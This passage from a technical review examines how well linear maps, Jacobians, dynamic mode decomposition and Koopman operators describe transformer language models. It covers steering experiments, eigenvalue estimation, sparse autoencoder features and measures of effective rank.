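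Central differences estimate the derivative of the score well, but they are a poor test of linearity because they remove or shrink the nonlinear terms. If adding an amount ε changes the score by gε + qε² + cε³, then subtracting the score at −ε from the score at +ε and dividing by 2ε gives g + cε². The quadratic term cancels, and at ε = 0.1 the cubic term contributes only 0.01c.

The energy experiment stays in the same range, targeting changes of 0.05 to 0.2 in the final score. If all 36 layers had a gain of 1, the best schedule for the largest target would add less than 0.006 at each layer. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their model as deliberately local, and their results fit that description. Their results support the claim that 32 shared directions capture most of GPT-2-large's first-order response to a concept vector. It is less clear whether the model predicts steering at practical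 strengths, especially since Stefan found that random changes to GPT-2 small's activations have little effect until they become quite large.

Another limitation is that the final concept score measures the model's internal state rather than its output. A vector added just before the last layer raises the score largely because the residual stream copies it forward, even if the model writes the same words. Raj's sweeps instead measured the probability of the answer that matches a behaviour. The most effective layers were 11 to 16 in three 32-layer models and 17 to 19 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5. A schedule that favours late layers because they raise the internal score might therefore be a poor way to change the model's behaviour.

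### Golden's exact linear equivalent

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) constructs a linear map for a given prompt that reproduces the network's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, includes a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision.

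The construction uses the fact that each operation in these models can be written as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input itself. The parts that depend on the input are the divisors in normalization, the attention weights, and the gates in the MLP's activation function, which multiplies each number by a gate between 0 and 1. Golden runs the prompt, holds all of these at their computed values, and differentiates what remains. The result, which he calls the detached Jacobian, is one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each input token, and

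output = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. The formula is exact apart from rounding because the models have no added constants in the relevant layers. The matrices change with the prompt, and computing them for eight tokens took 10 to 20 seconds on a GPU.

A one-line example shows how this matrix differs from the true Jacobian. The gated unit f(x) = x · σ(x) multiplies its input by the gate σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = −2 the gate is 0.119 and the output is −0.238. Holding the gate fixed gives the linear map 0.119 · x, which reproduces −0.238 exactly. The true derivative is

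f′(x) = σ(x) + x σ′(x) = 0.119 − 0.210 = −0.091,

because moving x also moves the gate. If we raise x from −2 to −1.9, the output falls by 0.009. The true derivative predicts this fall almost exactly, while the detached map predicts a rise of 0.012.

Normalization has the same effect on whole vectors. Making a vector 10% longer leaves its normalized copy unchanged, but if the divisor were held fixed, the copy would also become 10% longer. Multiplying the true Jacobian by the input therefore generally fails to reproduce the output, as Golden confirms, but the true Jacobian does give the correct first-order response to a small change. The detached Jacobian reproduces the output at one point but generally predicts the wrong response to even a tiny change. In the earlier version of the paper, Golden warns that this matrix becomes "extremely different" a short distance away.

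Exact agreement at one point is also easy to obtain. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights and can be separated by token, layer and component. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their leading output directions correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". But we cannot infer from their low rank how many state variables an intervention model needs, because the matrices omit every effect that works by changing a gate, an attention weight or a divisor.

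### Evidence from larger models

No one seems to have directly replicated the GPT-2 study on a larger or newer model yet. The closest evidence comes from Skifstad and colleagues, who use true Jacobians to control steering. They linearize each layer around the average activations for the desired kind of text and calculate how strongly to correct the concept score at every layer. The calculation balances errors in the score against the size of the injections, much as the minimum-energy formula does. They reuse the same matrices for all prompts and adjust the injections to the scores they observe.

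Reusing the matrices makes sense only if the Jacobians are similar from prompt to prompt. Skifstad and colleagues compared the strongest output directions of 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where even prompts about the same concept scored only around 0.5.

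The steering results give a more practical test. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations with and without steering. Both controllers have the same target concept scores, but only one uses Jacobians to predict what later layers will do.

| Model | No steering | Without Jacobians | With Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
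| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The Jacobians appear to help in the first three models, which suggests that a linear model can remain useful at strengths that change the text. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty. These experiments keep the full width of the residual stream, so they do not test whether 32 variables would be enough. They also do not compare predicted and measured gains.

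*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes another Jacobian technique, which averages the Jacobians from an intermediate layer to the output over many texts and uses the average to identify words related to what the model is computing. The review also describes a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, in which replacing one intermediate concept with another could change the answer to a factual question. This is evidence that first-order responses share some structure across prompts in a model much larger than GPT-2, but it does not measure the order of that structure.

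Other evidence complicates the idea that larger models are more linear. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute*, studied models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. In their preliminary experiments, the boundaries between these regions seemed to sharpen with more training compute. A larger model could therefore have a very predictable derivative inside a region and still respond more abruptly to an injection that crosses the boundary. An experimenter could test this by repeating the GPT-2 study on a current model with injections of 10 to 20% of the residual vector's length, comparing the 32-variable prediction with both the exact derivative and the measured response for each prompt.

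## Linear maps fitted across many prompts

A layer Jacobian describes how a network responds around one prompt. To describe what its layers usually do, we can record residual vectors from many prompts and fit one linear map to all of them. These maps predict ordinary activations quite accurately, but much of that accuracy comes from each layer copying its input.

### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which Schmid introduced in 2010 for fluid flows, starts from two matrices of recorded states. Each column of X is a state, and the same column of Y is the state one step later. The map with the smallest total squared error in Y ≈ AX is

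A = YX⁺,

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, the data rarely determine all of A. We therefore keep the r largest singular values in X ≈ UΣVᵀ and work with the r-by-r matrix

Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹.

For each eigenvector w of Ã, with eigenvalue λ, the vector φ = YVΣ⁻¹w is a mode, a direction in the residual stream. One application of the map multiplies the component along φ by λ. If the same map applied at every layer, a starting state with amounts b₁, b₂, … of the modes would become

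x(k) = b₁λ₁ᵏφ₁ + b₂λ₂ᵏφ₂ + …

after k layers. Modes with |λ| above 1 grow, those below 1 fade, and pairs of complex eigenvalues describe rotation.

A one-dimensional example shows how such a fit differs from a Jacobian. Suppose a layer computes f(x) = x + max(0, x), which doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged. If half of the recorded inputs are 1 and half are −1, the outputs are 2 and −1, and the best single multiplier is (2 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1.5. The derivative is 2 at the first input and 1 at the second. Raising the input by 0.1 therefore raises the output by 0.2 or 0.1, but the fitted map predicts 0.15 in both cases.

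The map still explains 90% of the sum of the squared outputs, since its squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared outputs add up to 5. This figure overstates how well the map captures what the layer does, because predicting that the layer leaves its input unchanged would already explain 80%.

### One map for all the layers

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti applied DMD to seven base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, four from Qwen2.5 and three from Llama 3. Their prompts came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject and model, they fitted a single rank-100 map to all the layer-to-layer steps from 100 prompts. They predicted each state from the true state one layer earlier, so errors could not build up.

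In Qwen2.5-3B, the average prediction error over all layers and subjects was 18.4% of the vector's length. The fit was much better in the middle of the network than at its ends.

| Layer step in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 1 (from the embedding) | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 4 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| 36 (the last) | 0.73 |

The other models showed the same pattern, with a median of 0.987 to 0.998 per step across all seven. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the network is nearly linear in its interior, with its nonlinearity concentrated at the two ends.

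"Variance explained" here means one minus the squared ratio of the error's length to the full vector's length. A value of 0.99 therefore means the error is 10% as long as the vector. If a layer's update is only a tenth as long as the vector, predicting no change also scores 0.99.

Kayal and Dashti tested this no-change baseline on five subjects. Its average error was 0.245, compared with 0.190 for the fitted map. Squaring the errors gives the share of the layers' changes that the map explains:

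No change: 0.245² = 0.0600

Fitted map: 0.190² = 0.0361

Share explained: 1 − 0.0361/0.0600 = 0.40

The map accounts for roughly 40% of the squared change that a layer makes. This is only an estimate, because both errors are averages over very different layers. The first three steps contribute about two-thirds of the fitted map's squared relative error. Kayal and Dashti give no baseline for individual layers, so it is unclear how much the map improves on copying in the middle layers, where the fit looks best. They also don't describe testing the map on prompts left out of the fit.

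The poor fit at the first few layers may come more from using one map for the whole network than from nonlinearity. Thirty similar steps in the middle largely determine the shared map, and least squares gives more weight to later layers because their vectors are longer. A separate linear map for the first layer might fit much better. In the comparison of pooled and separate fits described earlier, Dhor and Chen also found that sharing a map raises the error.

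In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) fit a separate map at each layer. They divide the map's error by the size of the layer's change, so predicting no change would give a ratio of 1. In LLaMA-2-7B the ratio averaged 0.45 in the early layers, 0.58 in the middle and 0.72 in the late ones, which means the maps explained about 80%, 66% and 48% of the squared change. The smallest GPT-2 had similar ratios of 0.52, 0.61 and 0.71.

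With separate maps, the early layers as a group look the most linear, which is the opposite of what the shared map suggests. However, the percentages are probably too high, because a map can fit a small number of vectors closely without describing the layer. Kim and colleagues used at most eight distinct prompts of up to 64 tokens each, which gives at most 512 different vectors. That is fewer than the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and far fewer than the 4,096 of LLaMA-2-7B.

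Claims that transformers are nearly linear go back at least to 2024, when Razzhigaev and colleagues published *Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear*. According to Kayal and Dashti, that paper found a similarity of about 0.99 between representations at adjacent layers after the best linear alignment, with the highest values in the middle layers. The score compares whole residual vectors, so the part of the residual stream copied from one layer to the next raises it, just as it raises the variance explained by DMD.

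### Topic fingerprints

Kayal and Dashti use their maps mainly to compare subjects. They define each subject's fingerprint as the space spanned by the 50 modes that contribute most to the recorded vectors. The distance between two fingerprints depends on the angles between them. If the model moves its representations along similar directions for two subjects, their fingerprints are close.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the nearest fingerprint belonged to a subject in the same broad category (science and engineering, humanities, social sciences or other) for 72% of subjects, against 24% by chance. Kayal and Dashti also compared the fingerprints with embeddings of the subjects' names from a separate text-embedding model. For 75% of subjects, at least one of the three subjects with the nearest fingerprints was also among the three with the nearest name embeddings, against 16% by chance. Across all pairs of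 subjects, though, the rank correlation between fingerprint distance and name-embedding distance was only 0.20.

The fingerprints are highly repeatable. When Kayal and Dashti split each subject's prompts into two halves and computed a fingerprint from each, 97% of the first-half fingerprints were closest to the second-half fingerprint of the same subject. The figure was at least 93% in each of the seven models.

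Surprisingly, econometrics, computer security and college computer science all have machine learning among their three nearest subjects. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may apply a shared kind of quantitative reasoning to all four. The prompts may also just share vocabulary and notation, which would make their activations similar at every layer.

Separating these explanations would require a static baseline that does not use how the vectors change from layer to layer, such as a subject's average activation or the principal components of its activations. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not test such a baseline and that it might recover the same groupings.

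One of their own results suggests it would. When they include all 100 modes, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors no longer affect the fingerprint, which becomes just the space to which the fitted map sends the 100 leading directions of the activations. This version scores 72% on categories and 74% on names, almost the same as with 50 modes. Since each layer largely copies its input, this space should lie close to the leading directions themselves, which can be computed without fitting a map. The fingerprints therefore show that activations differ reliably by subject, but give little evidence that the layers process the subjects differently.

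### Vision transformers and unstable training

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) also applies DMD across depth, but to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. It fits one map for each of three groups of tokens: the patches, the token that collects information for classification, and the extra "register" tokens. It averages the vectors in each group and scales the average to length 1 at every layer, which removes the growth in length that dominates some fits to language models. The eigenvalues therefore describe only changes in direction.

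Aswani and Jabari's *Dynamic mode decomposition along depth in vision transformers* (2026) has a more practical aim. According to Kayal and Dashti, it tests whether a low-rank linear map can replace a block of layers to make the model smaller. This is harder than predicting one step from the true state because errors accumulate. If each step adds an independent 10% error that neither grows nor shrinks afterwards, the total error after ten layers is about 32%.

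Kim and colleagues use DMD to predict whether training will fail. Before training starts, they fit a map at each layer and calculate the fraction of eigenvalues with magnitudes between 0.90 and 1.05. When these magnitudes are near 1, the layers hardly damp disturbances, so noise from training can persist through the network. They count a run as failed if the loss exceeds 50 or the gradient norm exceeds 500.

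This fraction separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.995 on a task in which small transformers look up the value paired with a key. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. The best gradient-based predictor reached 0.758, even though it used the first 500 steps of training.

The comparison is less impressive once we look at which runs failed. Of the 84 runs without normalization, 81 failed, while all 130 runs with some form of normalization succeeded. A predictor that checks only whether the network has normalization would therefore have an AUROC of

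(130 + 3 × 0.5) / 133 ≈ 0.99.

Only three of the runs without normalization succeeded, too few to show whether the eigenvalues can distinguish between networks of the same design.

Kim and colleagues' intervention gives better evidence that the eigenvalues matter. During training, they added a penalty that pushes eigenvalues below 1.05 and reduces the fraction close to 1. In networks without normalization, at high learning rates, the failure rate fell from 67% (16 of 24 runs) to 12.5% (3 of 24). Three general-purpose penalties that used the same amount of compute only reduced it to between 46% and 54%. The penalty also helped in language models with normalization, but the numbers are small. In the largest model, with 125 million parameters, failures fell from five runs to two.

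### The Koopman operator and its key condition

A linear map of the residual vector can't reproduce a nonlinear layer exactly, but a linear map of suitable functions of that vector sometimes can. Koopman showed in 1931 how to describe a nonlinear system this way. If F takes each state to the next one, the Koopman operator K takes any function g of the state to a new function:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

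Kg gives the value g will have one step later. K is linear even when F is not, because the next value of g₁ + g₂ is the next value of g₁ plus the next value of g₂. But K acts on infinitely many functions, and a computer can handle only a finite list.

A finite list works exactly if it is closed, which means that the next value of every function on the list is a linear combination of the current values of the functions on the list. Take a system with two variables:

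next x₁ = 0.9 x₁

next x₂ = 0.5 x₂ + x₁²

The list x₁, x₂ is not closed, because the next x₂ depends on x₁². Adding x₁² closes the list, because the next value of x₁² is 0.81 x₁². A 3-by-3 matrix with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81 then describes this nonlinear system exactly.

It is usually hard to find a short list of functions that is closed under a nonlinear rule. If the rule is next x = x², predicting the next x requires x², predicting the next x² requires x⁴, and so on without end. A transformer layer divides by the length of a vector and applies exponential functions inside attention, and the next layer does the same to the result with different weights. It seems very unlikely that a short list of functions is exactly closed under all these operations, so in practice the question is how large the error is.

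### Why the kernel lift did worse

Kayal and Dashti tried a large list of nonlinear functions, but it predicted much worse than the plain linear map. Each function measures similarity to one recorded vector xᵢ with a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

The width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kayal and Dashti tried several multiples of a standard value based on the median distance between samples. The best kernel version, at a tenth of the standard width, had an error of 0.64, compared with 0.190 for the linear map on the same five subjects. At twice the standard width and without whitening (their rescaling of the data), the kernel version's error was 11.83. An error above 1 is worse than predicting a vector of zeros.

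Kayal and Dashti do not explain the failure, but it probably follows from the form of the kernel. If σ is a tenth of the median distance, two vectors at that distance have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. Each function then describes little beyond the immediate surroundings of one sample. If σ is twice the median distance, the similarity is e^(−1/8), or 0.88, so most samples look alike. The fit then depends on tiny differences between nearly equal numbers, which greatly amplifies small errors. Because residual vectors grow with depth, the same width can also be too large for the early layers and too small for the late ones.

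Gaussian functions are also badly suited to copying. A layer's output is mostly a copy of its input, and copying is a linear function of the state, but a Gaussian function rises to a peak and falls back toward zero. The kernel method therefore has to approximate the copy by summing thousands of these peaks, whereas the linear map can represent it directly.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that the layers have no useful nonlinear structure. If a list of functions contains the original coordinates as well as nonlinear functions, an unrestricted least-squares fit can't have a larger training error than the linear map, because the coefficients on the added functions can be zero. Any disadvantage would come from overfitting or numerical error.

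Another option is to learn the functions from data. *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2026) combines Koopman theory with DMD to replace a network's layers with linear operations on transformed activations. *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (Aswani and Jabari, 2026) models how representations change across layers using an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode its input and decode it again. Training can bring the learned functions closer to being closed but does not guarantee closure.

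### Can data determine the eigenvalues?

Dhor and Chen ask whether different samples of text would lead to the same Koopman model. Their list of functions, Ψ, combines the leading principal components of the activations with random Fourier features, which are waves along random directions. With an attention write u as input, they fit

Ψ(next x) ≈ AΨ(x) + Bu

separately at each layer. A change of basis for Ψ alters A but not its eigenvalues, so they treat the eigenvalues as the quantity to recover.

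Their main theorem says that, with high probability, the largest error in the eigenvalues is at most

c κ √((N + log(1/δ)) / M).

N is the number of functions, M the number of samples and δ the accepted probability of failure. The constant c depends on how the functions are scaled and on the size of A. The condition number κ is 1 if the eigenvectors of A are perpendicular and grows as they become closer to parallel. The bound shrinks at the same M^(−1/2) rate as the bound for subspace methods. Dhor and Chen prove that no method can improve on this rate.

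The theorem assumes that the list of functions is closed. When it is not, the estimates still converge as the data grow, but to the eigenvalues of the best linear fit, which can differ from the true Koopman eigenvalues no matter how much data is used. With 32 functions at a middle layer, the fit's error was 30% of the size of the next values in GPT-2 small, 18% in Gemma-2-2B and 15% in Qwen3-8B-Base. The estimated eigenvalues therefore depend on the chosen functions as well as the network.

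To test the rate, Dhor and Chen fitted A separately to two halves of the data, taken from different documents, and matched the eigenvalues. They then measured how quickly the largest difference shrank as they added data. The predicted exponent is −0.5, so ten times as much data should reduce the difference by a factor of 3.2. The measured exponents were −0.286 in GPT-2 small, −0.329 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.506 in Qwen3-8B-Base, which correspond to factors of 1.9, 2.1 and 3.2.

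Only the Qwen result matches the prediction, and only for the largest error, which is the quantity the theorem bounds. The median error in the same model has an exponent of −0.338, so most of its eigenvalues converge more slowly than the exponent for the largest error suggests.

Dhor and Chen tried to explain the slow convergence. The results barely changed when they used a version of the method that resists extreme values or when they took fewer samples from each document. The remaining explanation is that they had too little data for the predicted rate to appear. The results from GPT-2 small fit this explanation, since the exponent was −0.504 with eight functions and −0.239 with 128. But in Qwen3-8B-Base, convergence became faster with more functions, so the explanation is incomplete.

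Eigenvectors are much harder to recover than eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny error in A can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle, and the closest eigenvalues in these fits differ by only about 0.003. Dhor and Chen, who had 400,000 samples for GPT-2 small, estimate that the eigenvalue guarantee requires about 10 million and the eigenvector guarantee about 6 × 10¹⁶. The constants in these estimates are uncertain, but no plausible correction would make the eigenvector requirement feasible.

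### Koopman modes and principal components

Even with perfect estimates, the modes would generally differ from the principal components of the activations. Principal components are perpendicular because they are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which is symmetric. If every principal component were also an eigenvector of A, A would have perpendicular eigenvectors and so be normal. So when A is non-normal, at least one principal component can't be a mode. This is the core of Dhor and Chen's proof, which applies to a stable A with distinct eigenvalues and random inputs.

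The eigenvectors of A can differ greatly from the principal components of the states. Suppose A has rows (0.9, 4) and (0, 0.5), and independent random inputs of equal size enter both coordinates at every step. The eigenvectors are (1, 0) and roughly (0.995, −0.1), only 6 degrees apart, and the matrix they form has a condition number of about 20. The first principal component of the state covariance is within 1 degree of the first eigenvector. The second must be perpendicular to the first, so it lies almost along the second coordinate axis, 83 degrees from the nearest eigenvector.

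In the real models, Dhor and Chen measured condition numbers of 79 for GPT-2 small, 38 for Gemma-2-2B and 495 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Unlike the eigenvalues, condition numbers depend on the scaling of the functions. Dhor and Chen caution that the theorem suggests a mechanism and is not an exact model of their experiments. The theorem also does not determine which set of directions matters more for a model's behaviour.

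Dhor and Chen tested this on indirect-object identification, a task that researchers have studied closely in GPT-2 small. After "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", for example, the model should predict "Anna". The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, and it averaged 3.23 over 4,096 prompts. They removed directions from the residual stream at layer 9 and measured how much the score fell.

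| Directions removed | Fall in score, 8 directions | Fall in score, 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | at most 7% | at most 7% |

The modes clearly carry information that the model uses, but principal components carry more of it. The modes also align poorly with the attention heads that perform the task. Even 96 of the 128 modes reached an alignment of only 0.26 with the heads that copy the correct name. Random directions reached 0.125, and the target was 0.8.

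The choice of modes is also unstable. Dhor and Chen selected the 16 modes that contributed most to the score, repeated the selection with other samples of text, and compared the spaces they spanned. The median agreement was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical spaces. Someone who identified these modes as the mechanism behind the behaviour would probably identify a rather different set after fitting the model to new text. This instability is expected, given how many samples are needed to estimate eigenvectors.

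Koopman modes might still be better at describing what passes between layers. To test this, Dhor and Chen predicted a later residual vector from a few directions at an earlier layer. They scored each choice of directions from 0 (the best possible choice) to 1 (a random one). Principal components beat the modes by 0.48 at a distance of one layer and by 0.12 at nine layers.

None of these experiments checks whether the fitted A predicts the effect of an intervention. Dhor and Chen derive a formula for how adding a vector at one layer changes the features several layers later. The formula multiplies each mode's share of the vector by that mode's eigenvalue once per layer. They leave testing it to future work. The formula assumes the same A at every layer, but their own measurements show that A changes with depth.

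### Sparse autoencoders and the seed test

Dhor and Chen study closure because of a problem with sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to find interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features and reconstructs each activation from a few of them, but two training runs on the same activations can find quite different features. Dhor and Chen argue that this happens partly because the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction at one layer, regardless of what the next layer does with the features.

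They compared how far different lists of 32 functions are from being closed. The table shows the error in predicting the functions' next values, relative to the size of those values.

| Functions | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components and Fourier features | 0.301 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| Random directions | 0.350 | 0.447 | 0.382 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.636 | 0.544 | 0.524 |

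The autoencoder features do worst, but this result depends on which 32 of the tens of thousands of features one selects. The table uses those that are active most often. Choosing the features whose activations vary most lowers the typical error to 0.70 times that of the principal components and Fourier features. Dhor and Chen preregistered the prediction that the ranking in the table would hold clearly in at least 80% of settings, but it held in 49%.

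In a second experiment, Dhor and Chen tested cause and effect by training new autoencoders on GPT-2 small with an added penalty for departing from closure. At the same sparsity, the difference between eigenvalues from two halves of the data fell by 41%. But the features became less consistent between training runs, with their average similarity falling from 0.53 to 0.43, so stable eigenvalues evidently do not require stable features. Reconstruction also became slightly worse.

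If eigenvalues characterize a network, they might also show whether two networks process information in the same way. Dhor and Chen proposed calling two models different if their eigenvalues differ more than those computed from two halves of one model's data. They tried this at three depths on models from different families and on three versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights.

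The test classified every pair as different, including all 36 comparisons between families and all 9 between versions of Pythia. Even the closest Pythia comparison exceeded the threshold by a factor of 4.6. The three versions have different weights, so this result isn't exactly wrong, but we can't use a test that separates them to determine whether two models have learned similar computations.

The threshold accounts only for sampling error. Each model has its own list of functions, fitted to its own activations, and none of the lists is exactly closed. Because of this, the eigenvalues would still differ however much data one collected.

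The size of the distance is more informative than whether it exceeds the threshold. At middle depth, the typical distance was 3.9 times the threshold between versions of Pythia and 9.2 times between models from different families. Dhor and Chen therefore suggest comparing the distance between two models with the distances among several training runs of each. That would require retraining the models, which is practical at 160 million parameters but rarely so for a large language model.

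## Choosing the model order and measuring effective state dimension

Nearly every fit described so far required choosing a number of dimensions, such as 32 state variables for GPT-2 or 64 directions of attention writes. A trained network's singular values are almost never exactly zero, so the choice depends on a rule for ignoring weak directions, and two reasonable rules can give very different numbers of dimensions for the same matrix.

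### How control engineers choose an order

The simplest method is to plot the singular values in decreasing order and keep those before a gap or bend. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, explain the bend for a low-rank matrix with added white noise (independent errors of equal variance in every entry). In a large n-by-n matrix with noise of standard deviation σ, the noise alone produces a continuous range of singular values up to about 2√n σ, where the bend appears.

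Cutting at the edge keeps some directions that the noise has distorted so badly that they do more harm than good. Gavish and Donoho prove that the cut with the smallest squared error is higher, at

(4/√3) √n σ ≈ 2.31 √n σ.

If σ is unknown, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value. Most singular values of a large, low-rank matrix come from noise, so the median gives an estimate of the noise level.

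The rule is designed to reconstruct the matrix accurately, not to count its true directions. One of Gavish and Donoho's examples has two true directions, with strengths of 1.7 and 2.5 in units of √n σ. Noise inflates a strength x to about x + 1/x, so they appear at about 2.29 and 2.90. Both are above the noise edge at 2, but 2.29 is just below the threshold, so the rule discards a real direction.

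Information criteria charge a model for its size. If V is the mean squared prediction error on N samples and k is the number of free parameters, we choose the order that minimizes

N ln V + c k,

where c is 2 in Akaike's criterion and ln N in the Bayesian one. Once we allow for the choice of coordinates, a time-invariant model of order n with one input and one output has 2n free parameters. With 1,000 samples, another state variable must therefore reduce V by at least 0.4% under Akaike's criterion and 1.4% under the Bayesian one. The likelihood-ratio test that Bacher and Madsen used on the Danish building makes a similar trade.

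To choose the model order by held-out prediction, we fit models of several orders to one part of the data, measure their errors on the rest, and pick the order beyond which a larger model no longer reduces the error. This method doesn't require a formula for penalizing model size.

### What counts as noise in a deterministic network

Recorded activations have no measurement noise beyond rounding, so "noise" could mean the difference between models fitted to separate samples of text, which Dhor and Chen measure with two halves of their data. It could also mean the structural error of the linear model.

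Gavish and Donoho's median rule can fail badly on an exact Jacobian, which contains neither kind of error. The rule sets its cutoff at nearly three times the median singular value, so it always discards at least half of the singular values. If a layer copied its input perfectly, all the singular values of its Jacobian would be 1, the cutoff would be 2.858, and the rule would discard them all.

A matrix estimated from data does contain sampling error, but that error is seldom white. In the Hankel matrix of a time-invariant system, for example, each measured response fills several entries, so its error appears in all of them. *ScreeNOT* (2020) extends the approach to correlated noise by deriving the threshold from the distribution of the noise's singular values. One would still need to decide which differences between prompts are noise and which are part of the network's behaviour.

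Information criteria favor overly large models in this setting. With a million samples, a 0.003% reduction in V is enough for the Bayesian criterion to favor adding another state variable. Since no low-order linear model is exactly right, the selected order will keep growing with more data.

Held-out prediction is safer because it measures an error we care about, but the split has to keep each document entirely in one half. Dhor and Chen point out that if tokens from one document appear in both halves, the halves look more alike than they should, and that this bias is worst in large samples.

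### Seven singular values, several dimensions

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 6, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 146.3, and pᵢ is each square's share of this total. Common measures of dimension give the following results.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Number of nonzero values | 7 |
| 99% of energy | Fewest values whose squares make up 99% of the total | 3 |
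| Median threshold | Values above 2.858 times the median | 3 |
| Entropy | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 2.3 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 1.9 |
| Trace over largest | 1 / p₁ | 1.5 |

Looking for a gap does not resolve the disagreement. The largest ratio between neighbouring singular values is from 3 to 1, which suggests an order of three, but the largest difference is from 10 to 6, which suggests an order of one. Some researchers also calculate the entropy from the singular values instead of their squares, which gives 3.7.

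Various papers call each of the last three measures in the table effective rank or effective dimension. The three agree only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Otherwise, the entropy measure exceeds the participation ratio, which exceeds the trace divided by the largest value. A matrix that scores 10 by one formula may therefore have more active directions than a matrix that scores 15 by another.

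A tolerance in the units of the output is easier to interpret. If these seven numbers were the Hankel singular values at one cut, keeping three state variables would allow an error of up to 1 for inputs of total size 1, and keeping five would allow an error of up to 0.2. If an error of 0.3 in a logit is acceptable, the effective state dimension is five, even though three directions carry 99% of the energy.

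### Effective rank in three language models

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from Fernando and Guitchounts (2026). They computed layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to estimate linearly how a small change at one layer alters the final residual vector. The table shows the entropy-based effective rank of the product over all layers, along with results from a separate experiment on non-normality.

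| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 42 |
| Width | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,560 |
| Effective rank, main analysis | 6.7 | about 42 | 5.9 |
| Effective rank, non-normality experiment, unaltered | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| Non-normal part removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| Non-normal part doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |

In Llama, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the full chain of layers. If we change the embedding slightly in a random direction, most of the squared change in the final vector should therefore lie along a handful of directions.

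Fernando and Guitchounts repeated the analysis on the untrained network, using checkpoints that OLMo's developers had published. The full product had an effective rank of about 326 before training, about eight times the trained value. They describe the reduction as two orders of magnitude, but they compare the trained value with 4,006, which is the effective rank of the untrained network's last layer alone.

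The effective rank of 326 is probably too low. To save computation, the products of OLMo's Jacobians were truncated to 512 singular values, so their effective rank could not exceed 512. This truncation matters little for a trained network with a few dominant directions, but in an untrained one it discards thousands of directions of nearly equal strength. The same limit applies to Llama, so the 436 for its last layer may also be too low. Gemma's products have no such limit.

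### How non-normality narrows the product

A matrix can map different inputs to nearly the same direction without having unusual eigenvalues. The matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but its singular values are 4.06 and 0.06, so its effective rank is barely above 1. Replacing the 4 with zero keeps the eigenvalues the same but makes both singular values 0.5, which raises the effective rank to 2.

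Fernando and Guitchounts did the equivalent at every layer. A Schur decomposition rotates a matrix into a triangular form, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the non-normal part above it. They multiplied the non-normal part by factors from 0 to 2, rotated back, and recomputed the product. Removing that part completely, with a factor of 0, raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three trained models but made little difference in untrained OLMo.

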